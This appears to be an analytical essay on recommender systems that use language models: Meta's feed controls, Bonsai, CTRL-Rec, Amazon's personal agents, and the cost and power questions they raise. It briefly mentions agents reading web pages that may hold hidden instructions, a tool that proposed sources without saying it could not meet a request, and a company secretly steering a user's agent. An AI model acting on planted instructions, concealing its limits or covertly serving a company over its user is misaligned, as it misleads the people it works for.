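A language model can rate a post against a written description without data on how other people reacted to it. Users can also tell the model what they want in ordinary language, clarify what they meant when prompted, and check its written record of their answers. Lazar and colleagues conclude that a recommender no longer needs mass behavioural data for any of its three tasks.

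If the ranking's quality comes mainly from the model's general training, it does not improve automatically with each new user. A small company, or one person with a downloaded model, could then compete with a platform. Lazar and colleagues compare setting up such a system to briefing a new human assistant, who can act on an instruction straight away.

A recommender can use a language model in two ways. In an LM-assisted recommender, the model labels or scores posts inside an otherwise conventional pipeline. In an LM-agent recommender, the model controls the process, including what to search for, which tools to use and what to show. Lazar (2024), in *Frontier AI Ethics*, describes an agent as a system whose language model can call on other software and take steps towards a goal without supervision, evaluating each result before the next step.

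Either design needs four modules: a preference profile, a record of the past feed, a source of candidate posts and a ranking engine. The table shows how a request for more tech news but no AI hype passes through them. The request comes from an example by Xu and colleagues, and the other details are invented.

| Module | LM-assisted recommender | LM-agent recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Preference profile, which the user can read and correct | Stores "wants tech news, doesn't want AI hype" | Asks whether the launch of a new AI model counts as hype, and stores the answer as well |
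| Record of the past feed, including its topics and how often they recurred | Lowers the score of a story that the user has already seen four times | Finds that yesterday's tech news was all about phones, and searches for chips and telecoms |
| Candidate source | The platform's usual shortlist | Searches of news sites, blogs, newsletters and several social networks |
| Ranking engine | Scores each post against the profile, and the platform adds this to its other scores | Compares the results, searches again if too few are good, and puts the rest in order |

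The biggest practical difference is where the candidate posts come from. An LM-assisted recommender chooses from the platform's shortlist, so if that list has only three tech posts and two are hype, it has one left to recommend. An agent can search for more, but it uses far more computation and reads pages written by strangers, which may contain hidden instructions.

### Shape Your Feed

Shape Your Feed, which Xu and colleagues presented at RecSys in 2026, is Meta's attempt to make a working feed respond to written requests. Users can type or speak to Meta's assistant, choose topics on a settings page, or tap one of several suggested reasons for liking or disliking a post. A language model writes these reasons for each post, so a user who dismisses an article about a chatbot might be able to choose between "less about AI" and "less hype".

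The system turns each request into entries in a written profile. It merges duplicates, strengthens interests that recur, removes entries that the new request contradicts and adds related interests. Whenever the profile gains something the user wants, the system searches Meta's posts for it in the background, ranks the results with a small engagement model and saves the best ones. "More tech news" would start a search, but "No AI hype" would not, because it only names something to avoid.

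When the user next loads her feed, the system adds some of the saved posts to the platform's normal shortlist. A language model scores every post against the profile, with positive scores for things she wants and negative scores for things she doesn't. The system removes posts that score below a threshold and orders the rest by

score = a × (match to request) + (1 − a) × (predicted engagement)

where a is a number between 0 and 1. CTRL-Rec, the system by Carroll and colleagues, adds a term for the user's request to a value model in a similar way.

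The effect of a request depends heavily on a. In this invented example, the system removes any post with a match below −0.5.

| Post | Match to request | Predicted engagement | Score with a = 0.2 | Score with a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report on a new chip factory | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Celebrity clip | 0 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Slightly breathless AI product launch | −0.3 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
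| "AI will replace every doctor by spring" | −0.8 | 0.9 | Removed | Removed |

When the blending weight a is 0.2, the worst of the hype disappears, but a milder example ranks first and the report the user asked for ranks last. The report ranks first only if a is above 0.31. Xu and colleagues do not give Meta's values for a or the threshold, so outsiders cannot tell how much a user's request affects the blended ranking.

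They call the system agentic because it keeps track of a user's requests and acts on them repeatedly. By Lazar and colleagues' definition, however, it is mostly an LM-assisted recommender, because the existing pipeline still supplies most of the posts and predicted engagement still affects the order of all of them.

#### How well it recognised a request

In offline tests, the scoring model correctly classified 98.85% of posts as matching or not matching a user's profile. But the other published figures imply that only about 3–4% of the posts matched, so a model that labelled every post a mismatch would have been right 96–97% of the time. The "correct" labels also came from other language models, though these agreed with human judgments 96% of the time on a separate benchmark.

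A smaller test with human labels gives clearer results. They imply that 87 of the 1,029 posts matched. The model found 65 of these and wrongly counted 21 other posts as matches. A much larger model without the special training found only 43. At this level of performance, the user who wants tech news would miss about a quarter of the suitable posts, and about a quarter of the posts labelled suitable would be wrong.

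Meta already predicted how likely a user was to press "Show less" or "Show more" on each post, but these predictions were worse at distinguishing posts that matched the user's profile from posts that did not. The 90th percentile of the "Show less" predictions was 0.208 for matching posts and 0.199 for the others, so the predictions were if anything slightly higher for the posts people had asked for. The "Show more" figures were 0.289 and 0.212, higher for matching posts, as expected. This supports Lazar and colleagues' complaint that behavioural records are a poor guide to what people say they want.

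#### What happened in the live feed

Xu and colleagues then ran an A/B test for several months on adult users in the United States and Canada. They compared the full system with the normal feed, and also tested the suggested reasons alone, without changing the ranking in response. The table gives changes relative to the normal feed, and an asterisk marks results statistically indistinguishable from zero.

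| Outcome | Suggested reasons only | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on the feedback controls | +3.30% | +2.90% |
| Posts dismissed | +0.68%* | −1.70% |
| Posts disliked | −0.13%* | −2.74% |
| Viewing of content on new interests | −0.029%* | +0.16% |

Better feedback buttons led people to give more feedback, but their feeds improved only when the system acted on it. The improvement was small, with people disliking about 2.7% fewer posts. This is an average over everyone in the test, including people who never gave feedback and would have seen little change, so those who did may have benefited more.

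The live test did not let participants type or speak requests in their own words, the feature that matters most for Lazar and colleagues' argument. Participants could only tap suggested reasons, because the researchers wanted to separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of a new interface. The trial therefore provides little evidence of how well the system handles requests in people's own words. It also relied on dismissals and dislikes as signs of a bad experience, and the published results include no survey of whether users preferred their new feeds.

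### Plain-language controls on Meta's apps

Facebook users have been able to press "Show more" or "Show less" on posts since 2022, according to Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022). Meta later renamed the buttons "Interested" and "Not interested". A user who presses "Not interested" cannot indicate whether they dislike AI hype, technology in general, or the person who wrote the post. Meta's newer controls let users be more specific.

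Threads users can ask to see more or less of something by writing a public post that begins "Dear Algo". Each request lasts three days, and the feature launched in the United States, New Zealand, Australia and the United Kingdom (PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*).

A request that lasts three days suits a passing interest such as a football final, but someone with a lasting dislike of AI hype would have to repeat the request more than 120 times a year. Having to ask in public also discourages the requests that might matter most. For example, a person recovering from an eating disorder may badly want fewer diet posts but not want to announce it.

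Instagram's version, "Your Algorithm", is a private panel for Reels, its short videos. Users can add or remove topics and see sample videos for each one, according to RTTNews' *Instagram Rolls Out New "Your Algorithm" Controls For U.S. Reels Users*. With a list of topics, a user can easily ask for "tech news" but can avoid AI hype only by removing AI altogether, unless Instagram offers hype as a topic.

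Facebook has come closest to accepting a full request. In October 2026 it added a chatbot prompt to its own "Your Algorithm" panel, where users can describe what they want in plain language (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). The prompt works for the main feed and Reels, and Facebook says that recommendations change immediately. The app is also starting to ask follow-up questions when someone presses "Interested" or "Not interested", so a user could explain that she disliked the hype.

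The panel starts from a list of interests that Facebook has inferred from the user's actions in the app. When she adds a new one, Facebook temporarily gives it extra weight, according to Hutchinson's *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (2026). This is a sensible way to collect evidence about a new interest. But if the interest's weight then depends on behaviour, a user who asks for serious tech news and keeps clicking on hype may end up with the same feed as before.

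### Bonsai

Bonsai shows what a feed can look like when the user's request is the starting point. El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2025), in *Bonsai*, describe this experimental feed builder for Bluesky, which works in four steps:

- Planning: The user describes the feed she wants. A language model, GPT-4o, suggests sources and writes rules for what to include or limit, all of which she can edit. For the tech news request, it might suggest a list of technology reporters and the rule "never show AI hype".
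- Sourcing: Bonsai collects posts from the chosen accounts, lists, searches and existing feeds. It starts with up to 100 posts per source from the past four days, and checks for new ones every half hour.
- Curation: GPT-4o scores each post from 0 to 10 against the rules. Posts that the user "strongly prefers" get 8 to 10, posts that no rule covers get 3 or 4, and Bonsai removes posts that score 0.
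- Ranking: Bonsai combines three orderings of the posts, by relevance, recency and popularity, using weights that the user picks from four presets.

Bonsai lies between the two designs. The language model helps choose where to search, as an agent would, but it then scores posts in a fixed sequence and doesn't search again if the results are poor.

Seven people judged 60 posts each from 14 randomly chosen feeds to check whether the feeds followed their instructions. They rated 70% of the posts relevant or perfectly relevant and 16% not relevant, and thought 7% should have been excluded because they broke a rule. These figures show that Bonsai usually does what people ask, but not how much better it is at this than the alternatives, because the raters did not judge an ordinary Bluesky feed for comparison.

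#### What users made of it

Fifteen Bluesky users tried Bonsai for a median of 11 days in the summer of 2025 and built 36 feeds. All but one were academics, so they were probably more patient with an experimental tool and more used to writing instructions than most people.

Bonsai's users asked for things that a keyword filter could not have provided. One had muted 30 words to avoid politics on Bluesky and still saw plenty of it. With Bonsai, that person could see researchers' posts about their research but not their posts about politics. An ordinary follow button cannot do that because it applies to everything an account posts.

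Four participants worked hard on their feeds and thought the effort worthwhile. Five were satisfied with the first version and changed little. The first feed disappointed the other six, who either gave up on Bonsai or built a different feed that suited them better. One of the six had asked for posts by local people and by accounts that his contacts followed. Bonsai had no data on either, but it suggested sources anyway, without telling him that it could not meet the request.

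Some wishes were hard to put into words. One participant could not describe her sense of humour, and another said he knew what he liked when he saw it. Others could describe what they wanted but felt uncomfortable doing so. One wanted to see less of a war that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was wrong to write this down when other people had to live through it. Another disliked writing rules that would create an echo chamber, while admitting that ordinary feeds had done the same without their input.

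People who feel this way may write the request they think they should make, which is another reason stated preferences can differ from considered ones.

### Which complaints these systems answer

The table shows how each system fares against Lazar and colleagues' four complaints. The last column covers the kind of personal agent they propose, which would collect material from across the web for a user.

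| Complaint | Shape Your Feed and Meta's controls | Bonsai | Personal agent, as proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass surveillance | Unanswered. Behavioural records remain, and requests add to them | Largely answered. It uses requests and public counts of likes, reposts and replies | Answered if the profile and the model stay under the user's control |
| Concentrated power | Unanswered. The platform still controls the data, the ranking and the weights | Partly answered. Outsiders build the feed, but depend on Bluesky's open data and a commercial model | Depends on who runs the agent |
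| Wants inferred from behaviour | Partly answered, as far as the weight on requests allows | Answered, apart from the popularity setting | Answered |
| Weak control over attention | Partly answered, for people who use the controls | Answered, for people willing to do the work | Answered in principle, with the same problem of effort |

Meta's systems may still be worth having, because users benefit from seeing fewer posts they dislike, and a platform can deliver that benefit to far more people than an academic project can. But a tool that blends requests into engagement scores doesn't address the first two complaints, and may make the first one worse. Xu and colleagues describe feeding users' written profiles back into the main engagement model as extra data, so a user who explains why a post upset her has given the platform information that years of clicks might not have revealed.

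El Malki and colleagues warn of "user agency theatre", in which a company points to controls that few people use while leaving its feed unchanged. This risk is real because most people ignore feed settings. Xu and colleagues themselves expect that people who rarely give feedback will mostly get the ordinary ranking.

#### Can a feed do without behavioural data?

Lazar and colleagues claim that users or regulators could forbid the collection of behavioural data without making the ranking worse. Evidence from the narrower task of matching a post to a written request is encouraging. Meta first trained its scoring model on labels from other language models, which raised the share of its matches that were correct from 47% to 78%. Adding users' own feedback raised that share by only one more point, and raised the share of suitable posts it found from 75% to 79%. The test labels also came from language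 models, so the comparison may understate what users' feedback contributed.

A recommender also has to choose among the posts that match a request. "Tech news without the hype" may describe hundreds of posts a day, and the user would enjoy some far more than others for reasons she has never put into words. Records of her behaviour contain evidence about those reasons. Several Bonsai users wanted a feed that combined their instructions with what it could learn from their actions. One said, "I'm very lazy and I want to be more in control", and hoped to get that control without much effort.

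Nobody has run the experiment that would settle the matter, which is to compare two versions of one feed that use the same posts and requests, one with behavioural data and one without. A trial of Shape Your Feed with a set to 1 would have come close, but the published trial compares only the blended system with the ordinary feed.

A feed could also use some behavioural data without mass surveillance. Bonsai's popularity setting relies on likes, reposts and replies, which Bluesky makes public. Some participants suggested choosing examples of posts they liked, which would reveal their tastes without recording every pause and click. These options weaken Lazar and colleagues' claim that language models can replace behavioural data entirely, but most of their complaint about surveillance still holds.

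The written profile creates its own privacy problem because anyone who steals it can read it. It might say "going through a divorce, worried about drinking, no posts about weddings", whereas a list of 256 numbers means little to a thief. Lazar and colleagues acknowledge that user control becomes more important as these profiles become more accurate.

#### Would power only move to the companies that run the models?

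Lazar and colleagues expect cheaper and smaller models to spread power more widely. In July 2025 they thought it plausible that people could run that year's most capable models on their own devices within two years. A personal recommender may not need anything so powerful. Meta's scoring model has 8 billion parameters, which is small enough for a good laptop. With special training, it found more suitable posts than a model almost nine times its size without that training.

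But running the model is only one source of power. Someone also has to index what people post, and building one index for everyone is much cheaper than having each user search the web separately. Lazar and colleagues reply that local models could make a rough selection before stronger ones refine it, and that the owner of a shared index need not also control the ranking or the audience. The index's owner would then have less power than a platform has today, but could still leave posts out.

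Most people would probably use an agent from a large company, as they do with search engines and email. Lazar and colleagues concede that such agents could give technology companies finer control over people's lives than platforms have now. An agent that also handles a user's messages and shopping would have more information about her than a social network does. The company could instruct it to favour certain news sites, and she couldn't discover this by checking her profile, because the instruction would not be stored there.

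The premise about power therefore supports a weaker conclusion than Lazar and colleagues hope for. Language models remove one reason for concentration, the need for a huge store of behavioural records, but a company could still gain the same position by controlling the model, the index or the app that everyone uses. A written profile would at least be easy to take to a competitor, if the company lets users export it.

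#### Who speaks for society in a personal feed?

Lazar and colleagues want the profile to include relevant societal values, which behaviourism leaves out, alongside personal preferences. This can conflict with a user's control over her own feed. If she can delete those values, they are just more preferences, and the people who would benefit most from them may be the first to remove them. Preventing her from deleting them gives somebody else permanent influence over what she reads.

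Lazar and colleagues think that worries about filter bubbles, in which people see only what they already agree with, are exaggerated, because people can already shut out opposing views and most don't, and because an agent can follow an instruction to keep a feed varied. This is reasonable, but someone has to give that instruction, and users may not. When Milli and colleagues built feeds from what Twitter users said they wanted, the feeds contained less from the other political side.

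#### Would personal agents make social media less social?

Lazar and colleagues also consider the objection that agents could turn social media into a "ghost town", where software collects posts and hardly anyone visits. People on social media form their tastes partly by seeing what their friends like and argue about. Someone who reads a private digest of the day's tech news takes no part in this, and the people who wrote the posts do not know that she read them.

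They reply that designers can decide which tasks an agent should take over and when it should bring people into direct contact. For example, an agent might summarise news reports but show a friend's post in full, with a reply button.

Bonsai offers some support for this. One participant was glad she could like or reply to a post without worrying that it would change her feed. Others said they followed colleagues out of politeness and appreciated a feed that did not then fill up with those colleagues' posts. Separating the feed from behaviour may make people freer to be sociable. However, Bonsai's users were still reading Bluesky in the Bluesky app, where they saw the original posts and their authors.

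The reply is less convincing for agents that gather posts from many networks. An agent that supports social interaction is possible, but each user has little reason to insist on one. A reader loses almost nothing by taking a summary without liking or replying to the posts, but if all of a writer's readers do this, the writer gets no response and may eventually stop posting.

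## Finding candidate posts at an affordable cost

An agent that gathers posts from many networks has to find them before it can rank them. Platforms find posts using engagement records. A replacement needs another way to search millions of posts, with little enough computing power to run whenever somebody opens the app.

### Why the shortlist limits everything after it

Suppose a user would value 40 of today's posts more than all the others, and the shortlist contains only 10 of them. A perfect ranker would put those 10 at the top, but the user would still miss the other 30.

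A stage's recall is the share of wanted posts it keeps, and the recall of successive stages multiplies. In the test with human labels, Meta's scoring model for Shape Your Feed found about 75% of the suitable posts. If a shortlist had a recall of 25%, a model with 75% recall working from it would deliver 0.25 × 0.75, or about 19%, of the wanted posts, which is 7.5 of the 40 on average. Making the scoring model perfect would add 2.5 posts, while doubling the shortlist's recall would add 7.5.

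Carroll and colleagues make this point about browser extensions and other tools that only re-rank a feed. The posts missing from an engagement-based shortlist are also unlikely to be random. The first stage might drop a thoughtful post that few people click on, even though a user might ask for posts like it. Shape Your Feed adds posts from its own searches for this reason, and MySky lets users choose where posts come from.

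### What it would cost to read everything

The simplest way to avoid a bad shortlist is to have a language model read every post for every request. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and companies charge by the token. If a post takes 300 tokens, reading a million posts takes 300 million tokens. Reading a shortlist of 500 posts takes 150,000 tokens. For someone who refreshes their feed five times a day, that adds up to 750,000 tokens a day.

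The table shows what this costs with three OpenAI models. The rates for the two cheaper models come from Franzen (2026), *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, and the rate for the most expensive comes from a November price comparison, *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026).

| Model | Price per million input tokens | One request, a million posts | One request, 500 posts | A year of five daily requests, 500 posts each |
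|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $30 | $0.015 | $27 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $600 | $0.30 | $548 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $2,400 | $1.20 | $2,190 |

These figures exclude the instructions, the user's profile and the model's answers. The answers add about 8% to the bill if Luna generates five tokens per post.

Even the cheapest model is far too expensive to run on every post, but some services could afford to run one on a shortlist. At Luna's list price, this would cost $4,500 a day for a feed with 60,000 daily users, about the size of MySky, and $7.5 million a day, or $2.7 billion a year, for a platform with 100 million. A company that ran its own model would probably pay less.

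The price of a given level of AI performance is falling quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering maths, science and games of skill fell 13-fold a year. The longer report they summarise, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), measures this trend from 2023. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower fall of five to ten times a year. It also cites earlier work in which the yearly fall was 24.5-fold on one maths benchmark and only 3.23-fold on another.

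For recommenders, the estimates of slower price declines are probably the better guide. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given ability falls about 75-fold a year when models first reach it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Judging whether a post is hostile or about technology is an old ability, since GPT-4 could do much of it in 2023. At 4.7-fold a year, the $27 in the table would fall to about $6 after one year and just over $1 after two. It would be about five years before reading a million posts cost what reading 500 does now, compared with three years at the 13-fold rate.

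Speed is a separate problem. The extension that Piccardi and colleagues used on X took about three seconds to process a batch of 35 posts. At that pace, a million posts would take almost 24 hours. Running many copies of the model at once would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation.

A full reading can still be useful as an occasional test. For $30, an engineer can have Luna read a million posts to find the best matches for one user's request, then count how many were on the ordinary shortlist. Repeating this for 200 volunteers would cost $6,000. It would give the company an estimate of the shortlist's recall, which testing the ranker alone cannot provide, though the estimate would be only as good as Luna's judgment.

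### Cheaper ways to search

#### Labelling each post once

Many judgments about a post are the same for every reader. When a post first appears, a model can score it for constructiveness, toxicity or each of the 19 values in Schwartz's theory, and the recommender can store the scores. Applying a user's weights to them then takes only a few multiplications.

If a network publishes a million posts a day, labelling all of them with Luna costs about $30 a day. Scoring a separate shortlist for each user costs 7.5 cents per user per day, so labelling everything is cheaper once the service has more than 400 users. Because the labels cover the whole pool, the system can use them to choose candidates as well as to rank them.

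However, designers must choose the labels in advance. A stored score for "technology" helps a user who wants tech news, but no label is likely to match "posts about the bus cuts in my town, from people who actually take the bus". Adding a label later means reading the old posts again.

#### Searching coarsely, then closely

A recommender can also discard most posts with a method that needs little compute, then run its best model only on the rest. Platforms already do this, and the personal agents that Lazar and colleagues propose would too.

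Suppose an inexpensive search finds 500 posts, Luna reads them all, and Sol reads Luna's best 50. Each request then costs 1.5 cents for Luna and 3 cents for Sol, whereas having Sol read all 500 would cost 30 cents. However, each added stage can lose good posts. If each of three stages keeps 80% of the wanted posts it receives, only 51% reach the user, and a better final model cannot recover posts that earlier stages dropped.

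#### Dual encoders and nearest-neighbour search

The initial low-compute search usually relies on a dual encoder, like X's. The system can compute the posts' embeddings in advance, so each request needs only one new embedding.

Comparing the request with every stored post would still take time, so large systems use approximate nearest-neighbour search. One common version sorts the embeddings into groups of similar posts. It first compares the request with the centre of each group, then searches only the closest groups. With a million posts in 1,000 equal groups, searching the ten closest takes 1,000 comparisons with group centres and 10,000 with posts, instead of a million. The search occasionally misses a good match in a group it skipped.

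A dual encoder is less precise than a language model that reads the request and the post together, because it has to summarise the post before receiving the request. Negative requests are especially difficult because an ordinary text embedding tends to place "no AI hype" close to posts full of AI hype, which share its subject. The encoders need training on suitable requests and judgments, which CTRL-Rec provides.

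#### Generative retrieval

Generative retrieval skips the comparison. The system gives each item a short code, called a semantic ID, and similar items have codes that start with the same symbols. A model takes the user's history and generates the code of an item to show next, one symbol at a time, as a language model generates a sentence. Four symbols with 256 options each allow about 4.3 billion codes.

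Carroll and colleagues consider this approach expensive and hard to scale to large collections, but companies have begun to use systems of this kind. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) lists OneRec, from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, among the recommenders in commercial use and reports significant gains from them. It also lists efficiency as an open problem for the field.

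Generative retrieval models usually learn to predict the next item a user will interact with, so they can reproduce engagement ranking. A company could instead train them on posts that users said they valued, but would have far fewer training examples.

### How CTRL-Rec searches with a written request

Carroll and colleagues designed CTRL-Rec so that a written request can affect which items a recommender retrieves, as well as their final order. The method starts from an ordinary value model and adds one term:

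score(u, i, r) = base score(u, i) + w × v(u, i, r)

The base score is the usual weighted sum for user u and item i. The new term v(u, i, r) is how satisfied the user would be with the item given her request r, and w is the weight on that request.

A language model could estimate v directly, but it would have to judge every item again for each new request. CTRL-Rec instead has a language model make a large number of sample judgments during training, then trains two encoders, f and g, to imitate them:

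v(u, i, r) ≈ f(u, r) · g(i)

The encoder f turns the user and her request into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and g does the same for the item. Because g depends only on the item, the system can calculate g(i) for every item in advance. For each new request, it then computes one embedding, f(u, r), and a set of dot products.

In a made-up example with two numbers per list, a gentle film has g = (0.8, 0.2) and a horror film has g = (0.3, 0.9). A request for something gentle produces f = (0.9, 0.1), which gives the gentle film a score of 0.74 and the horror film 0.36. If the user then asks for something frightening, f changes to (0.1, 0.9) while each film's g stays the same, and the scores become 0.26 and 0.84.

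The same trick can combine a request with predicted engagement in a single search. If the base score is also a dot product, p(u) · q(i), the system can append w × f(u, r) to p(u) and g(i) to q(i). The dot product of the two longer lists equals the base score plus w times the estimate of v.

In their experiments, however, Carroll and colleagues got better results by ranking all the films on each score separately and then combining the two ranks. They suspect this worked better because the scores had very different distributions. An item's rank depends on every other item, so a single nearest-neighbour search cannot produce this combined ranking. A large platform might have to retrieve a shortlist for each score and merge the shortlists.

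#### Training the encoders

The training data came from MovieLens, a public collection of about 32 million film ratings by 330,000 users. Carroll and colleagues used three language models to turn it into examples:

- Claude 3.5 wrote a summary of each of the roughly 87,000 films, including its plot, tone and critical reception.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash read users' rating histories and invented requests they might make. These ranged from passing moods to standing rules, comparisons such as "like Blade Runner but comedic", and exclusions such as 1990s horror without zombies.
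- Llama 3.1 70B judged how well randomly chosen films matched each request, on a scale from 1 to 5.

For the last step, the researchers averaged the five numbers, weighting each by the probability the model gave it, rather than taking the most likely number. If Llama gives a probability of 0.5 to 4 and 0.5 to 5, the film scores 4.5. Averaging gives the encoders more detailed information to learn from.

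This produced 220,000 judgments, about as many as it would take to judge all 87,000 films directly for two and a half requests. Carroll and colleagues estimate that, for 10 million items and 1,000 simultaneous requests, the encoders would be at least 100 million times more efficient than direct scoring.

#### Results with films

In a simulation, the researchers picked two MovieLens users at random and tried to make the first user's ten recommendations resemble the second's. One method used only genre and decade filters. The other added CTRL-Rec, with a language model simulating a user who could revise her written request up to three times.

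Filters alone closed much of the gap. Adding written requests removed about 30% of the remaining distance between feeds that were already similar, and up to 45% for those furthest apart. The method can therefore steer recommendations substantially, but real users would probably do worse, because the simulated user could see the feed it was aiming for and the researchers kept its best attempt.

Carroll and colleagues also tested CTRL-Rec with 19 users of Letterboxd, a site where people rate films. Each participant spent eight minutes with the filters alone and eight minutes with both the filters and written requests, in varying order. An asterisk marks differences that are not statistically significant.

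| Measure | Filters only | Filters and written requests |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to control (1–7) | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Could express preferences (1–7) | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Satisfied with recommendations (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Effort required (1–7) | 3.4 | 3.6* |
| Films marked "Interested" | 14% | 16%* |
| Films already watched | 15% | 5% |

Participants benefited most clearly from being able to say what they wanted. One knew the "vibe" she was looking for but could not assign it to a genre. Another began with a detailed request, then made it vaguer on purpose because she did not want exactly what she had asked for. Several found films they had never heard of.

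Carroll and colleagues conclude that written requests did not reduce engagement. But the study had only 19 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate loss, and pressing "Interested" is not the same as watching a film. The researchers recruited partly through university Slack channels and personal connections, and participants were 27 years old on average.

They also gave the request a weight of 0.995, but engagement still affects the results because the weights apply to ranks. Assuming the two weights add up to 1, a film ranked 50th for the request and first for engagement places above one ranked first for the request and 10,000th for engagement. In a catalogue of 87,000 films, even a tiny weight on engagement can remove a good match that few people watch.

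#### From a film catalogue to a live feed

Films are a convenient test because they stay relevant for years, whereas a social feed consists mostly of posts from the past few days. The language models' training data probably covered many of the films, and the models could write detailed summaries of them. That data contains nothing about a joke posted ten minutes ago, which may make sense only to people who saw the post it mocks. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly test truly new items.

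A live system would have to calculate an embedding for every new post within minutes, which platforms already do. Its encoders would also have to handle names, slang and controversies that emerge after training. If training ended in June, a request in September for "less about the strike" might retrieve posts about the wrong strike.

People also want different things from a film search and a feed. A participant in the study needed one good film for an evening and could judge the suggestions at once. Someone who asks a feed for less political anger wants the request to keep working for weeks without removing the news. CTRL-Rec scores items individually, so it cannot handle a request such as "half local news, half science". Its results are good evidence that encoders can learn to search by written requests, but they do not show how much a social media user would benefit.

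### Finding posts without a platform

CTRL-Rec still needs somebody to supply the items. A platform has all its own posts, while an independent recommender has to collect them. Lazar and colleagues suggest an agent that checks research archives, institutional websites, small forums and web feeds, and follows the user's friends across Bluesky, Threads, LinkedIn and Mastodon. Such an agent could draw on three kinds of source:

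- Open protocols are public rules for exchanging posts. Networks such as Bluesky and Mastodon use them, so outside software can collect posts without scraping the app.
- Web feeds, such as RSS, are files in which a site lists its newest items. They are easy to read, but the user or agent has to know which sites to follow.
- Crawlers follow links and copy the pages they find. They can discover unfamiliar sites, but they miss pages behind a login and may not return to a page until hours after it changes.

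Following known sources costs very little. If 200 sites and accounts each publish ten items a day, an agent can read the first 300 tokens of each item with Luna for about 6 cents a day. It can pass all 2,000 items to the ranker, so it does not need a clever retrieval system.

Searching for unfamiliar sources costs more. Suppose an agent makes ten searches and reads 20 results of 300 tokens each time. The results total 60,000 tokens, but the agent processes 330,000 if it rereads all earlier results after each search. With GPT-6.2 Astra, this costs $2.64. OpenAI charges a twentieth of the normal price for text it has already processed and stored, which could reduce the cost to about 59 cents. That might be reasonable for a daily digest, but few people would pay it every time they opened an app.

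#### What behavioural data adds

An independent recommender can collect a post's text but may not learn how readers responded to it. On a platform, the responses of the first few hundred viewers are an early sign of whether a post is worth showing to others. For example, two explainers on the same subject might both be clear and equally close to the user's request, but after 100 views each, 15 people have shared one and 3 have shared the other. That difference is unlikely to be chance, and it may reflect something the language model missed, such as a fresh argument or a mistake that experts noticed.

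Public counts of likes and reposts can replace some of this information, but they usually don't show how many people saw the post. Fifty likes from 500 viewers suggest a much better post than 50 likes from 50,000, but an outsider may be unable to tell the two apart. Older posts and posts by famous authors will therefore have an advantage unless the recommender compares each post with others of the same age by accounts of similar size.

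Early reactions can also mislead, since people may share an explainer because it infuriates them. Losing the data therefore removes some bad evidence along with the good. Lazar and colleagues do not measure how much worse a recommender would be at choosing new posts without this data. It could replace part of the data by asking a few willing readers whether a new post was worth their time.

### Keeping the profile on the user's side

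Some behavioural data can stay with the user. *Enabling User Agency in Scalable Content Recommendations with Large Language Models* (Li, Van den Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Amazon in which each user has an agent that keeps their history and writes their profile. Websites receive an embedding of the profile and return matching items.

The agent and the websites need to use the same embeddings. The training data comes from a language model, which reads articles and suggests interests that might lead someone to each one. For example, it matched an article about a post by Rihanna with "Pop music and celebrity news". Training moves the embeddings of each article and its suggested interests closer together and pushes those of unrelated pairs apart. This step uses no records of what people read.

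The agent then builds the profile from one user's history. It infers possible interests from each item she chose, groups similar ones and gives each group a short description. It sets the weights by finding those that best separate the items she chose from the ones she saw and ignored. An article's score is the weighted sum of its similarities to her interests:

score(c) = Σₖ wₖ sim(dₖ, c)

Here c is the article, dₖ is an interest and wₖ is its weight. A website can multiply each interest's embedding by its weight and add the results to get one combined embedding, so it needs only one search.

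This is efficient, but it can crowd out a smaller interest. Suppose a user has weights of 0.7 on basketball and 0.3 on monetary policy. A mediocre basketball article with similarities of 0.6 and 0 to these interests scores 0.42, while an excellent article on interest rates with similarities of 0.1 and 0.9 scores 0.34. She might see only basketball, although she wanted roughly a 70–30 split. The agent could avoid this by searching for each interest separately.

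The agent tests its profile on a part of the user's history that it set aside. A language model then writes a new version based on examples of what the profile ranked well and badly. The process runs for up to ten rounds, and the agent keeps the version that performs best.

#### How well the personal agents did

Li and colleagues tested the system on MIND, a Microsoft dataset of news articles and clicks, and on book data from Goodreads. They averaged the results of five runs, each with 300 randomly chosen users. The table shows how often each system ranked an item the user chose above one the user did not. Guessing would score 50%.

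| System | Behavioural data used | News | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRMS | Many users' histories | 67.8% | 60.3% |
| GLIMPSE | Many users' histories | 71.7% | 66.6% |
| Personal agents | Each user's own history | 76.9% | 69.6% |

The competing systems could learn from about 94,000 users for news and 23,000 for books, which makes the result encouraging for anyone who wants to make recommendations without pooling everyone's behavioural data. Another competitor, MINER, scored only 51.5% on news, barely better than guessing, so the researchers may not have got the best performance from every system.

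The shared embeddings were essential. Without the special training, the agents' score on news stayed around 55% and fell over successive rounds. An independent recommender therefore can't search well with just any text embedding.

The experiment tested ranking more than candidate generation. Each news run had about 3,600 articles for 300 users, or roughly a dozen per person, and the news site had already selected these articles to show. Finding the right dozen among millions of items is harder. The agents also learned from clicks and book choices, so they predicted revealed preferences, although they described those preferences in words that a user could correct.

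In a separate test with 100 users, adding a topic to the profile led the system to recommend it in 88% of cases. After the researchers deleted a topic, the system still recommended it to 15% of users, often because another interest overlapped with it. The system has no way to represent a dislike, so a user could add "tech news" to her profile but not "no AI hype".

The website never sees the user's history or the wording of her profile, but the embedding only weakly protects her privacy. The website has the same embedding model, so it could compare her embedding with those of thousands of possible interests and make a good guess at which ones she has.

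Li and colleagues designed the profiles to work across many websites, but tested each profile on data from only one. Rival companies would have to adopt the same embedding model. If they refused, an agent could build a separate profile for each company, but this would take more computation and make switching between companies less convenient.

### Whether a shared index recreates central power

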